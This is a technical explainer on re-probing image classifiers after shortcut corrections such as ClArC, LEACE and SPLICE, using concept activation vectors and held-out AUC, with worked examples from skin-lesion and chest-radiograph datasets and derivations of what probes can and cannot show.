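# Re-probing a corrected network with concept activation vectors as a validation metric

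## What re-probing is and how it is done

Image classifiers sometimes learn to predict a label from a feature of the training images that is irrelevant to the task. Several methods can correct a trained network that does this, and re-probing is a way to check the result. A developer runs the corrected network on images with and without the feature, records its internal activations, and trains a small new classifier on them to tell the two sets of images apart. If this classifier does clearly worse than one trained the same way on the original network's activations, the correction has removed some of the information about the feature, but the network may still be using it.

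Skin-lesion diagnosis is a standard example. ISIC 2019 is a public collection of about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions. Some show a colourful band-aid beside the lesion, but only in the class "melanocytic nevus", a benign mole. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, on these images and reached 82.15% accuracy on a held-out tenth. This accuracy doesn't reveal whether the network relies on band-aids, because the held-out images come from the same collection and have band-aids only in the same class. They then estimated a direction inside the network representing the band-aid and added it to the activations of every image at one of the later layers. The mean probability of the benign class rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and the mean probability of the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. The network could therefore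 classify a melanoma photographed next to a band-aid as a harmless mole. Rulers and skin markers push predictions towards malignancy, since they tend to lie beside malignant lesions, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*.

The band-aid is an artifact, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artifact to predict the label, and a correction is any change to a trained model, or to its training, meant to stop the model from using a shortcut. After a correction, the developer of the skin-lesion classifier mainly wants to know whether a band-aid still affects the diagnosis. She may also want to know whether the network's activations still encode band-aids, because later training could make the model rely on them again.

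### Activations and concept activation vectors

Any layer with $m$ neurons divides the network into two parts. The layers up to and including it form a feature extractor $a$, which turns an image $x$ into $m$ numbers called activations. The later layers form the head $\tilde f$, which turns the activations into a prediction, so the whole network is $f(x) = \tilde f(a(x))$. In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a grid of values instead of one number. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues keep only the largest value from each grid.

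Now take a set of images and label each one $t=+1$ if it contains the artifact and $t=-1$ if it does not. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the $m$-dimensional activation space that represents the artifact, estimated from such a set. The usual recipe is to train a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of image and keep its weights. The result is a filter-CAV. With a support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice, the weights $h$ and an offset $b$ minimise

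$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;1-t_i(h^\top a(x_i)+b)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert .$$

The sum penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the fit favours small weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose an alternative that needs no classifier, the pattern-CAV (signal-CAV in some papers):

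$$h^{\text{pat}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[a(x),t]}{\sigma_t^2},$$

the covariance between each neuron's activation and the artifact label, divided by the variance of the labels. Because the label takes only two values, this vector simply points from the average clean activation to the average artifact activation.

The two kinds of CAV can point in quite different directions. Suppose the artifact shifts activations along a horizontal axis while unrelated variation spreads them along a slanted line. A classifier separates the images better if its weights tilt away from the slanted line, because that narrows the spread of its scores. The filter-CAV therefore tilts away from the horizontal, while the pattern-CAV stays on it. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) inserted artifacts into images and compared each CAV with the average change in VGG-16's activations. The cosine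 similarity was above 0.9 for pattern-CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs from SVMs and the other regression methods. However, filter-CAVs are better at telling the two groups of images apart, and *Navigating Neural Space* recommends them for detecting whether a concept is present, as re-probing does.

Separability is how well a specified kind of probe tells artifact images from clean ones on held-out data. It is usually scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) of the projection $h^\top a(x)$, which is the probability that a random artifact image gets a higher value than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Reliance is how much the artifact changes the model's predictions. Separability depends on the activations and the probe, not the head, so an artifact can be separable even if the model doesn't rely on it. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of methods for auditing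 networks, tested melanoma classifiers whose training data contained a planted microscope artifact at varying rates, and found that probes and CAVs also flagged artifacts the model had never learned to use. This is expected because a timestamp in the corner of an image, for example, changes the activations of almost any network that responds to edges, whatever the network was trained for.

### Five kinds of correction

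Three of the main corrections use a CAV and belong to the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, needs no retraining. It edits the activations at one layer, the correction layer, each time the network makes a prediction. It replaces $a(x)$ with $a(x)-vv^\top(a(x)-z)$, where $v$ is the CAV scaled to length one and $z$ is the average activation of clean images. This sets every image's value along the artifact direction to the clean average and does not change the activation in perpendicular directions.

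Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), from the same paper, adds the artifact direction to activations from all classes during fine-tuning, so the direction no longer carries information about the label. Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the correction layer.

Dreyer and colleagues introduced Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which fine-tunes the head with the extra loss term $(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h)^2$, the squared rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the CAV. The layers up to the correction layer stay frozen because the CAV would no longer point at the artifact if they changed.

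The other two corrections don't use a CAV. Last-layer retraining keeps the feature extractor unchanged and fits a new final layer on a small dataset in which every group (each combination of label and artifact) has equal weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the argument for last-layer retraining is that ordinary training already learns good features and only the weights on them need adjusting.

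Group-robust training changes the objective. Its main example, Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-off group in place of the average loss.

Nearly all of these methods require someone to label which images contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several of them on small, heavily skewed datasets and found that this requirement hinders their use in practice. The labels are convenient for re-probing, though, because they can also train the probe. The methods also differ in which weights they change, and for several of them this determines in advance the result of a re-probe at the correction layer.

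### The re-probe, step by step

1. Choose the layer. The correction layer is the obvious candidate, but the result can vary a good deal with depth, so a single layer is rarely enough.
2. Collect artifact images and clean images, preferably ones that played no part in the correction. The artifact images can come from the dataset's own annotations, or the developer can paste the artifact onto clean images. Annotations need a second look: in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues inspected the supposedly clean images that scored highest on a ruler CAV and a pacemaker CAV, and found unlabelled rulers and pacemakers among them.
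3. Divide the images into a part for fitting and a part for scoring. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), which trains an artifact detector on a network's last convolutional layer, takes all the available artifact images, allows at most five clean images for each, and holds out 20% of the set. If the developer has pasted artifacts, an image and its altered copy belong in the same part.
4. Run the corrected model on all the images, record the activations at the chosen layer, fit the probe on the fitting part and compute its AUC on the scoring part.
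5. Do exactly the same with the original model, keeping the images, the split, the pooling, the type of probe and the search over regularisation strengths identical.
6. Compare the two scores with each other and with chance.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat a CAV as a random quantity whose distribution comes from the images used to compute it, and point out that it can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples, here the clean images. If the developer draws one clean set for the original model and another for the corrected model, a difference in AUC may be due to the change of images.

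*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies the procedure to gender, race and age instead of an artifact. The paper examines SFID, a method that tries to remove such attributes from the embeddings of vision-language models by replacing the dimensions that carry most of the attribute. The experiment replaced 100 of 512 dimensions in embeddings of FairFace, a dataset of faces, trained logistic-regression probes on the original and on the altered embeddings, and compared their test accuracies. Accuracy fell by less than 1% and stayed far above the chance rates of 50% for gender, 14.3% for seven race categories and 11.1% for nine age groups. The developer needs the original model's score to see that the intervention had little effect, because the new score alone shows only that the attribute is still readable.

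Scoring the original model's CAV on the corrected model's activations takes less computation than fitting a new one, but it tests only the old direction. After P-ClArC, the AUC is always exactly 0.5 at the correction layer, which looks like success, because every image has the same value $v^\top z$ along the old CAV. Other directions may still separate the images, and only a new probe will find them. If the correction retrains the feature extractor, the activation space can also shift so that the old direction no longer corresponds to band-aids but some new direction does. Any claim about the layer as a whole therefore requires a new fit.

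The re-probe gives an answer about separability. Together with a measurement of reliance it leaves four possibilities.

| | Reliance fell | Reliance did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Separability fell** | The layer holds less linearly readable information about the artifact, and predictions depend on it less. | The head still responds to the artifact, through whatever trace remains or through a form that the probe cannot detect. |
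| **Separability did not fall** | The artifact remains readable, but the head makes less use of it. | The correction did not work. |

The equation $f(x)=\tilde f(a(x))$ explains the apparent paradox in the upper right cell. The head receives only the activations, so if adding a band-aid to a photograph changes the prediction, it must also change the activations. A probe that scores near chance on such a model has failed to detect this information, perhaps because it is not linearly encoded or because the probe had too few examples.

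### How the correction papers measure success

Papers on CAV-based correction mostly report how much a model relies on the artifact. Their most direct measure is accuracy on two versions of the test set, one clean and one with the artifact in every image. Dreyer and colleagues hid a message in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values of some ISIC images, all from one class. A VGG-16 trained on this data scored 76.2% on clean images and 34.9% on images with the message. After RR-ClArC, it scored 74.3% and 57.0%. For an invisible artifact like this one, the remaining gap is a fair estimate of the remaining reliance. For a visible artifact, the gap can overstate reliance, because a pasted band-aid, for example, may cover part of the lesion. Work on last-layer retraining and Group DRO usually reports worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining each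 label with the presence or absence of the artifact.

Another measure is artifact relevance. An attribution method such as Layer-wise Relevance Propagation distributes the model's output backwards over the pixels. *Reactive Model Correction* defines the score as the sum of absolute attributions inside a mask of the artifact divided by the sum over the whole image. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into ISIC images, and 62% of a VGG-16's relevance fell on them. RR-ClArC reduced this to 55% with an SVM's filter-CAV and to 26% with a pattern-CAV. The measure cannot be used for artifacts without a location, such as a change in brightness.

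The same paper also reports sensitivity to a ground-truth direction, which is the change in an image's activations when the artifact is inserted. The TCAV score is the fraction of artifact images for which a small step along this direction raises the model's output for the class. A score of 0.5 indicates no consistent influence, so the papers often report the distance from 0.5. Since TCAV counts only signs, a model that depends strongly on the artifact can get the same score as one that depends on it slightly.

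These measures do not always agree. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) planted a text artifact in ISIC images and applied A-ClArC to an EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. Accuracy on images with the artifact rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, close to the 87.3% on the original test set, but the share of relevance on the artifact also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Accuracy should carry more weight here, because reliance concerns the model's predictions, which an attribution map describes only indirectly. *Reveal to Revise* suggests that A-ClArC encourages alternative strategies without directly penalising the use of the artifact.

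Papers in this literature use separability to grade CAVs before any correction. *Navigating Neural Space* reports the AUC of both CAV types at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* computes AUC on unseen test images to measure how well a CAV can help annotators find more images with the artifact. After the correction, both papers use the reliance measures instead.

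The Reveal to Revise loop comes closest to re-probing, but it does not compare the CAV's held-out score before and after correction. The developer first reveals an artifact by looking for outliers in the model's explanations or among its learned concepts. They then model the artifact, typically by fitting a CAV and using it to locate the artifact in the image, before revising and evaluating the model. They repeat these steps with the revised model until nothing more needs fixing. Each pass therefore fits a new CAV, but only for use in the next correction. The evaluation step measures artifact relevance and performance on the original and artifact-laden test sets.

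Pahde and colleagues corrected a VGG-16 in three passes, for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers, with a method that penalises the model's attention inside a mask of the artifact. They kept the earlier penalties on throughout so that the model would not re-learn the artifacts already corrected. Over the three passes, the share of relevance on band-aids fell from 45.5% to 15.7% and on rulers from 24.2% to 8.5%, while accuracy on the original test set went from 80.1% to 79.9%. The skin-marker pass alone reduced the band-aid share to 35.0%, before any correction for band-aids. Pahde and colleagues think the network's features for the two artifacts may overlap, which is a reason to re-probe for related artifacts as well as the targeted one.

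## What theory says the re-probe must find after each correction

For several correction methods, a developer can work out the result of a re-probe at the correction layer without running it. The result depends on which weights the method changes and, if the method edits activations, on which direction it removes. Running the re-probe can still expose a bug in the code, but it cannot show whether the correction worked, because the method determines the score in advance.

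### Corrections that leave the activations unchanged

RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to and including the correction layer, so the feature extractor $a$ is the same before and after the correction. Each image therefore produces the same activations, and a probe refitted on the same images with the same settings has exactly the same weights and held-out AUC, whether or not the correction succeeded. This is also true at every earlier layer and for nonlinear probes.

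In one experiment, Dreyer and colleagues trained VGG-16 to estimate a child's age group from a hand radiograph, with some training images from one age group artificially brightened. Accuracy was 78.8% on unaltered test images and 49.8% when every test image was brightened. After RR-ClArC, accuracy on the brightened images was 77.7%. The correction layer was the last convolutional layer, and every layer up to and including it stayed frozen, so re-probing there could not detect the improvement.

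The same identity applies to A-ClArC, which also changes only the later layers. For last-layer retraining, it holds across the whole backbone, since only the final linear layer is refitted. That layer can become insensitive to an artifact that a probe easily detects. If the artifact shifts the average activation by a vector $\delta$, a linear output with weights $w$ shifts by $w^\top\delta$. With 512 neurons, the weights for which this product is zero form a 511-dimensional space, so the layer can usually still predict the label without responding to the artifact's average effect.

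The score at a frozen layer should not change after the correction, so re-probing that layer also checks the procedure. If the score changes, the images, the split or the pooling must differ between the two runs, or the layer wasn't fully frozen. Batch normalisation is a common cause of incomplete freezing, because its running averages of the activations continue to update during fine-tuning unless the developer switches the updates off separately.

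Theory predicts much less about the layers after the correction layer. The RR-ClArC penalty applies to the network's output, so the artifact may fade in the first layer of the head, or it may survive to the last layer and have no effect there. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers to re-probe, but ResNet-18 has only normalisation, averaging and one linear layer after its last convolution, so a correction at that depth leaves almost nothing to re-probe except the predictions. When Group DRO trains the whole network, theory gives no identity or guarantee for any layer. A network can reach a low worst-group loss whether or not the artifact is still readable, so a re-probe gives new information at every layer.

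### Projection along a pattern-CAV

P-ClArC does change the activations. Its edit, with the scaled CAV $v$ and the reference point $z$ (usually the clean average), can be rewritten as

$$a'=(I-vv^\top)a+vv^\top z .$$

Let $c=\operatorname{cov}[a,t]$ be the covariance between the activations and the artifact label. The second term of the equation is the same for all images, so it contributes nothing to the covariance, and

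$$\operatorname{cov}[a',t]=(I-vv^\top)c=c-v\,(v^\top c).$$

The pattern-CAV is proportional to $c$, so scaled to length one it is $v=c/\lVert c\rVert$. Then $v^\top c=\lVert c\rVert$, and $\operatorname{cov}[a',t]=c-c=0$. Because the label takes only two values, zero covariance means that artifact and clean images now have the same average activation in every direction, not only along $v$.

If the two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as the hinge loss of an SVM or the logistic loss, can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A linear probe gives each image a score $s=w^\top a'+b$, so the two groups also have the same average score $\bar s$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. The probe's total loss is therefore at least as high as if it had assigned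 $\bar s$ to every image. This inability to beat a constant guess is called linear guardedness, and the 2023 paper that introduced the erasure method LEACE proved that equal averages are necessary for it as well as sufficient. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of removing sensitive attributes from image embeddings, points out that with a strictly convex loss like the logistic, the best probe gives every image the same score, so its AUC on the data used to fit the eraser is exactly 0.5 by construction. An auditor therefore can't use that AUC to judge how a probe would do on new images.

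A chance-level re-probe score is also little evidence of how well the corrected model works. Dreyer and colleagues used pattern-CAVs for P-ClArC, so the derivation applies to each of their P-ClArC experiments. On the radiographs, P-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy on brightened images from 49.8% to 77.4%. On the ISIC skin lesions with a hidden message, it cut EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% on clean images and from 62.9% to 29.6% on images with the message. A linear re-probe on the data used to compute the CAV has to score at chance in both cases, although the correction helped the first network and severely damaged the second.

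A re-probe also cannot detect a badly chosen reference point $z$, because $z$ drops out of the covariance, but it does affect the head's output. In a logistic-regression example, Anders and colleagues show that setting $z$ to the average clean activation keeps the outputs for clean samples unchanged, while including artifact samples in the average moves the decision boundary towards the middle of the two classes.

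### Projection along a filter-CAV

Anders and colleagues originally took $v$ from the weights of an SVM, which makes it a filter-CAV. The covariance after projection is still $c-v(v^\top c)$, but its length is $\lVert c\rVert\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, so it is zero only if they are parallel. At a cosine of 0.6, 80% of the difference between the group averages remains. The SVM directions of Dreyer and colleagues had cosines below 0.6 with the true artifact shift.

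Correlated variation unrelated to the artifact is one cause of the divergence, and the scale of the neurons is another. Pahde and colleagues show for logistic regression that if the artifact's neuron takes values ten times as large, the neuron's weight becomes ten times smaller, even though the artifact now shifts the neuron ten times as far. Normalising each neuron beforehand fixes the scale problem but not the correlation problem.

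The following example has two neurons with equal scales, so that only correlation matters. Clean images have average activation $(0,0)$ and artifact images average $(2,0)$, so the artifact raises the first neuron by 2 and has no effect on the second. The two groups are equally large. Within each group, the activations are normally distributed, each neuron has variance 1, and the neurons have a correlation of 0.8.

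A probe that reads only the first neuron classifies 84% of images correctly. The best linear probe also uses the second neuron, because it predicts part of the irrelevant variation in the first. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within each group, the best weights are

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

and the groups lie $\sqrt{4/0.36}\approx3.33$ standard deviations apart along this direction. The accuracy is the normal probability below half that distance, which is 95%.

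If the developer removes this filter direction, all activations lie on a line in the perpendicular direction $(0.8,1)$. The group averages are still 1.25 apart along this line and the standard deviation is 1.33, so the averages are 0.94 standard deviations apart and a new probe scores 68%. If she removes the mean-difference direction $(1,0)$ instead, only the second neuron still varies. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so a new probe scores 50%.

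Before any correction, the shift in the mean does not affect the output of a head that reads only the second neuron, even though a probe can detect the artifact with 95% accuracy. The table gives the probe's accuracy and the artifact's average effect on the head's output.

| Direction removed | New linear probe | Effect of the artifact on the head |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 0 |
| filter direction $(1,-0.8)$ | 68% | 0.98 |
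| mean-difference direction $(1,0)$ | 50% | 0 |

Removing the filter direction made the artifact harder to read, but it also made the head respond to it. The projection subtracts a multiple of $(1,-0.8)$ from each activation, and the multiple is larger for artifact images. As a result, the second neuron, which the artifact had never affected, now rises by 0.98 on average when the artifact is present. A developer who looked only at the re-probe would have recorded a partial success.

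RR-ClArC has the same weakness when it uses a filter-CAV, but a re-probe at the correction layer can't detect it. A linear head that fully satisfies the penalty must have weights perpendicular to the CAV. The filter direction gives weights proportional to $(0.8,1)$, so the head responds to the artifact, while the mean-difference direction gives weights proportional to $(0,1)$, so it doesn't. The re-probe returns 95% in both cases.

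Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on main-task features even under conditions that favour it. They assume that separate neurons carry the concept and the main task, and that the concept neurons separate the two concept groups perfectly. A maximum-margin probe still puts weight on the task neurons if they separate the few examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes concept and task features, and no later projection can undo the mixing. On four text datasets, three of them real, they applied this kind of projection to classifiers that did not use the concept at all. Afterwards, the classifiers used the concept or did worse on their main task, whatever the correlation between concept and task.

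A developer might respond to the 68% score by projecting again. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection. Because several directions can each capture part of the relation, the procedure fits a linear classifier for the attribute, projects out its direction, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. In the two-neuron example, the second round removes the remaining direction, $(0.8,1)$. The re-probe then scores 50%, but every image has the same activation, so the head gives them all the same output. Kumar and colleagues show that, in general, enough rounds leave every input with the same activation, provided each new classifier finds a direction that the earlier ones did not cover.

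### LEACE and SPLICE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the group averages equal, and among all affine maps that do so it changes the activations least on average. For a single artifact label it simplifies to

$$a'=a-c\,\frac{g^\top(a-\mu)}{g^\top c},\qquad g=\Sigma_a^{-1}c,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma_a$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all images. The vector $g$ is the direction of a least-squares classifier, so it is a filter, while $c$ is the pattern. LEACE thus estimates from the filter how much of the artifact an activation contains and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the two-neuron example it leaves the second neuron alone and replaces the first with its best linear prediction from the second, $1+0.8a_2$. The average squared change is 1.36, whereas replacing the first neuron with its overall mean costs 2.

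SPLICE goes a step further by protecting information about the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the matrix $P$ that changes the activations least while satisfying two constraints:

$$P\operatorname{cov}[a,t]=0,\qquad P\operatorname{cov}[a,y]=\operatorname{cov}[a,y].$$

Here $y$ is the task label. The first constraint gives linear guardedness for the artifact, and the second leaves the covariance with the diagnosis unchanged. A solution exists as long as the two covariances are not parallel.

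Projection along the pattern-CAV, LEACE and SPLICE all delete the same direction, $c$, and differ only in where they map the rest of the activation. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear model refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after any two projections that delete the same directions, if its loss has a unique minimum. A re-probe is such a model, so its predictions are the same after all three methods. He and colleagues, who call the method SPLINCE, found differences from LEACE of at most 0.009 in AUC for refitted linear models on chest radiographs. A frozen head usually gives different predictions after each of the three. The choice among them therefore matters most when the head stays frozen, as in P-ClArC, but a linear re-probe does not detect the difference.

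### Where the guarantee stops

Linear guardedness concerns only averages, so it guarantees less than a re-probe score of 0.5 suggests. A threshold on the activation can still partly separate artifact images from clean ones. Suppose that after projection the activation along some direction is 0 for every clean image, while for artifact images it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so a logistic probe learns to predict a constant. Yet the rule "artifact if above 0.5" classifies 87.5% of a balanced set correctly, and the raw activation has an AUC of 0.75. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which proposed removing the mean difference to hide protected attributes, acknowledges that a few outliers can pull the mean in this way, though the method worked better in its tests than iterative projection. This problem is easier to run into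 with AUC, which depends only on the ranking of the scores. If the solver stops with weights close to zero, but not exactly zero, the AUC can be well away from 0.5.

A larger gap is that a nonlinear probe may still detect the artifact. Suppose activations are −1 or 1 on clean images and −2 or 2 on artifact images, with the two values in each group equally common. The averages match, but the absolute value separates the groups perfectly. Two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute it: $|a|=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. A linear probe one layer later can then detect the artifact without error, and so can the rest of the head. Linear layers preserve equal averages, but a ReLU may not, so a chance result at the correction layer does not guarantee one at the next layer. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar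 example with two points per group, in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

Trained networks show the same gap. He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They applied it to embeddings from four pretrained image models, for 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe always scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new images, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

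The linear probes score slightly above 0.5 for a different reason. The guarantee holds for the images used to estimate the direction, and an estimate from a finite sample differs slightly from the true direction. He and colleagues show that, in coordinates rescaled to equal variance, the squared difference left between the groups grows in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of fitting images. An eraser that worked as designed can therefore still leave a held-out score of 0.54.

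An eraser that needs each image's artifact label can add information about the artifact. EleutherAI's post *oracle leace*, on a version of LEACE that uses the true label, warns that the method can increase the information a nonlinear model can extract while removing what a linear model could use, and advises against training deep networks on its output. P-ClArC applies the same map to every image, so it cannot add information. A developer who projects only the images flagged by an artifact detector loses this protection. The flagged images then all have the same value along $v$ while the others still vary, and a nonlinear probe can look for the cluster at that value. Holstege and colleagues classify the conditional projection in *Reactive Model Correction* as a method that gives up linear guardedness to preserve more information about the task.

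### The class in which the direction was estimated

Artifacts are a problem precisely because they correlate with the label, and this complicates what the covariance $c$ measures. Let $q$ be the share of moles in a skin-lesion dataset, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of band-aid images among moles and other lesions, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average activations of the two classes, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances with the band-aid label within each class. If the label is coded as 0 or 1, the overall covariance is

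$$c=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The last term points from other lesions towards moles and has nothing to do with band-aids. In ISIC, band-aids appear only beside moles, so $\rho_0$ and $c_0$ are zero. If half the images show moles and few of those have band-aids, the pattern-CAV is roughly the true band-aid shift plus half the difference between an average mole and an average other lesion. Projecting it out stops a linear re-probe from detecting band-aids in the estimation data, but it also removes some of the information used for diagnosis.

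Anders and colleagues describe A-ClArC as estimating the artifact shift within a single class, as the average activation of that class's artifact samples minus the average of its clean ones. Projecting out this direction guarantees equal averages for artifact and clean samples only within that class. A re-probe that compares band-aid moles with clean images of all lesions can still score well above chance, because whether an image shows a mole helps predict whether it has a band-aid.

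He et al. prove that if an artifact correlates with the label and the activations still carry a linear signal for the label, no correction can give images with and without the artifact equal average activations both overall and within each class. Even if band-aids left no trace within either diagnosis, band-aid images would still differ from the rest on average, because more of them show moles. A correction could remove this overall difference only by pushing band-aid images away from clean images of the same diagnosis. A re-probe pooled across diagnoses would therefore still score above chance after an ideal correction, one that leaves the activations with no information about the artifact beyond what the diagnosis implies.

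They measured the effect on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, with collapsed lung (pneumothorax) as the diagnosis and a chest tube, the usual treatment, as the artifact. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung, and the diagnosis alone separates tube images from the rest with an AUC of 0.886. They fitted LEACE to the embeddings of RAD-DINO, an image model pretrained on chest radiographs, and a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. Within each diagnosis, a linear classifier still reached 0.564 and 0.530 on embeddings for which the overall guarantee held exactly. A variant that removes the artifact within each diagnosis lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

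The overall constraint also hurt diagnostic performance. In the main experiment, LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear pneumothorax classifier on new patients from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant reduced it to 0.865. Under LEACE, patients who already had a tube became harder to diagnose than untreated ones. Some of the original 0.907 probably came from the classifier's use of tubes as a shortcut, but the variant also did better than LEACE on images without a tube, so removing the shortcut explains only part of the loss.

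### Probing before or after the inserted projection

P-ClArC inserts an extra layer into the network. A re-probe on the activations entering this layer returns the original score exactly, because nothing before it has changed. A re-probe on the activations leaving it gives the result derived above for the chosen direction. Both re-probes measure the same corrected model at what most people would call the same layer.

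The difference is partly a matter of bookkeeping. If the next layer is linear, with weights $W$ and offset $b$, then

$$Wa'+b=W(I-vv^\top)\,a+(Wvv^\top z+b).$$

Anders and colleagues use this identity in their logistic-regression example. The developer can delete the inserted layer and give the next layer the weights $W(I-vv^\top)$ and the new offset, and the network will make the same prediction for every image. The activations at the correction layer are then the original ones, so the re-probe score there doesn't change. Because the score falls from 0.99 to 0.5 in one version and stays at 0.99 in the other, it cannot on its own measure how much the model relies on the artifact.

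In convolutional layers, the guarantee can depend on how the developer pools activations. Suppose she estimates the CAV on one pooled number per channel but projects the activations at every position in each channel's grid. If she pools by averaging, projecting before pooling gives the same result as projecting after, so the guarantee carries over to the pooled activations. If she keeps the largest value from each grid, as Pahde and colleagues do in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, the order matters, because the maximum of the projected values is generally not the projection of the maxima. The group averages then need not be equal.

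### Direction drift

All of these results assume that the layers before the correction layer stay fixed. Group DRO can change them, and so can training that penalises attention to an artifact in the image. Dreyer and colleagues mention that a developer could also fine-tune on clean data after RR-ClArC, with no layers frozen. If the earlier layers change, the old CAV was computed in an activation space that has since changed.

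In the two-neuron example, suppose fine-tuning rotates the activations by 90 degrees and the head adjusts so that the network's predictions stay the same. The artifact now raises the second neuron by 2 and has no effect on the first, so the AUC of the old pattern-CAV $(1,0)$ falls from 0.92 to 0.50. A new probe finds the rotated direction and scores 95%, as the original probe did. A developer who scores only the old CAV will wrongly conclude that the artifact is gone. Fitting a new probe avoids this error because an unregularised linear probe performs equally well after any invertible linear change of the activations.

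*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) measured such drift in an image model fine-tuned to recognise individual animals. It compared probes for biological concepts such as sex, fitted separately before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between their directions was about 0.95 in the first layer and fell gradually to 0.25 in the last. The old probes still transferred well to the fine-tuned model through most of the network and degraded only near the output. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a concept's representation has changed meaningfully, since probes with quite different weights can rank the images almost identically. Testing the old probes on the fine-tuned model is a more direct check, and the results suggest that an old CAV is least reliable in the late layers, where CAV-based corrections often intervene.

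Adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while a second classifier tries to predict a protected attribute from its activations, can lead to the same mistake. The activations keep changing during training, so the second classifier, called the adversary, may fail only because it hasn't kept up with them. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) tested the language model BERT after fine-tuning it against an adversary that predicted gender. Neither a linear adversary nor a small neural network made gender harder to predict from the representation.

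## How the layer and the probe change the result

The score of a linear probe at the correction layer follows from theory. In other cases the developer has to measure the score, which depends partly on choices unrelated to the correction, such as the layer, the kind of probe, the scaling of the activations and the pooling. Any of these choices can hide a real change in the network or make the network seem to have changed when it hasn't.

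### Separability from layer to layer

In a network without connections that bypass a layer, each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before, so information about the artifact cannot increase with depth. Linear separability can increase, because a layer can rearrange information as well as discard it. A ReLU can make a hidden artifact linearly readable, as in the absolute-value example. A linear layer makes the artifact linearly unreadable if its weights are all perpendicular to the artifact's direction.

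The kind of artifact matters too. Pahde and colleagues note in *Navigating Neural Space* that networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in earlier layers, and more abstract ones such as band-aids closer to the output. A brightness shift and a band-aid can therefore have quite different curves across the layers of the same network.

A direction found at one layer also generally has no exact counterpart at the next. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson et al., 2024) calls two concept vectors consistent if adding the first at one layer has exactly the same effect, for every input, as adding the second at a later layer. An affine layer with weights $W$ allows this, since adding $v$ to its input always adds $Wv$ to its output. A ReLU generally doesn't, because the effect of adding a vector depends on the input. If an artifact adds 2 to a neuron, the ReLU's output rises from 1 to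 3 in an image where the neuron was at 1, but stays at zero in an image where it was at −3. No single vector reproduces both effects. The paper recommends computing CAVs at several layers for this reason.

The developer should plot the probe's held-out AUC at every layer for both the original and the corrected model, and mark the correction layer. After RR-ClArC or A-ClArC, the two curves must coincide up to the mark because those layers are frozen. After P-ClArC, the corrected model's curve drops at the mark. If it rises again afterward, later layers have made the artifact linearly readable again. Group DRO has no correction layer, so the curves can differ at any layer.

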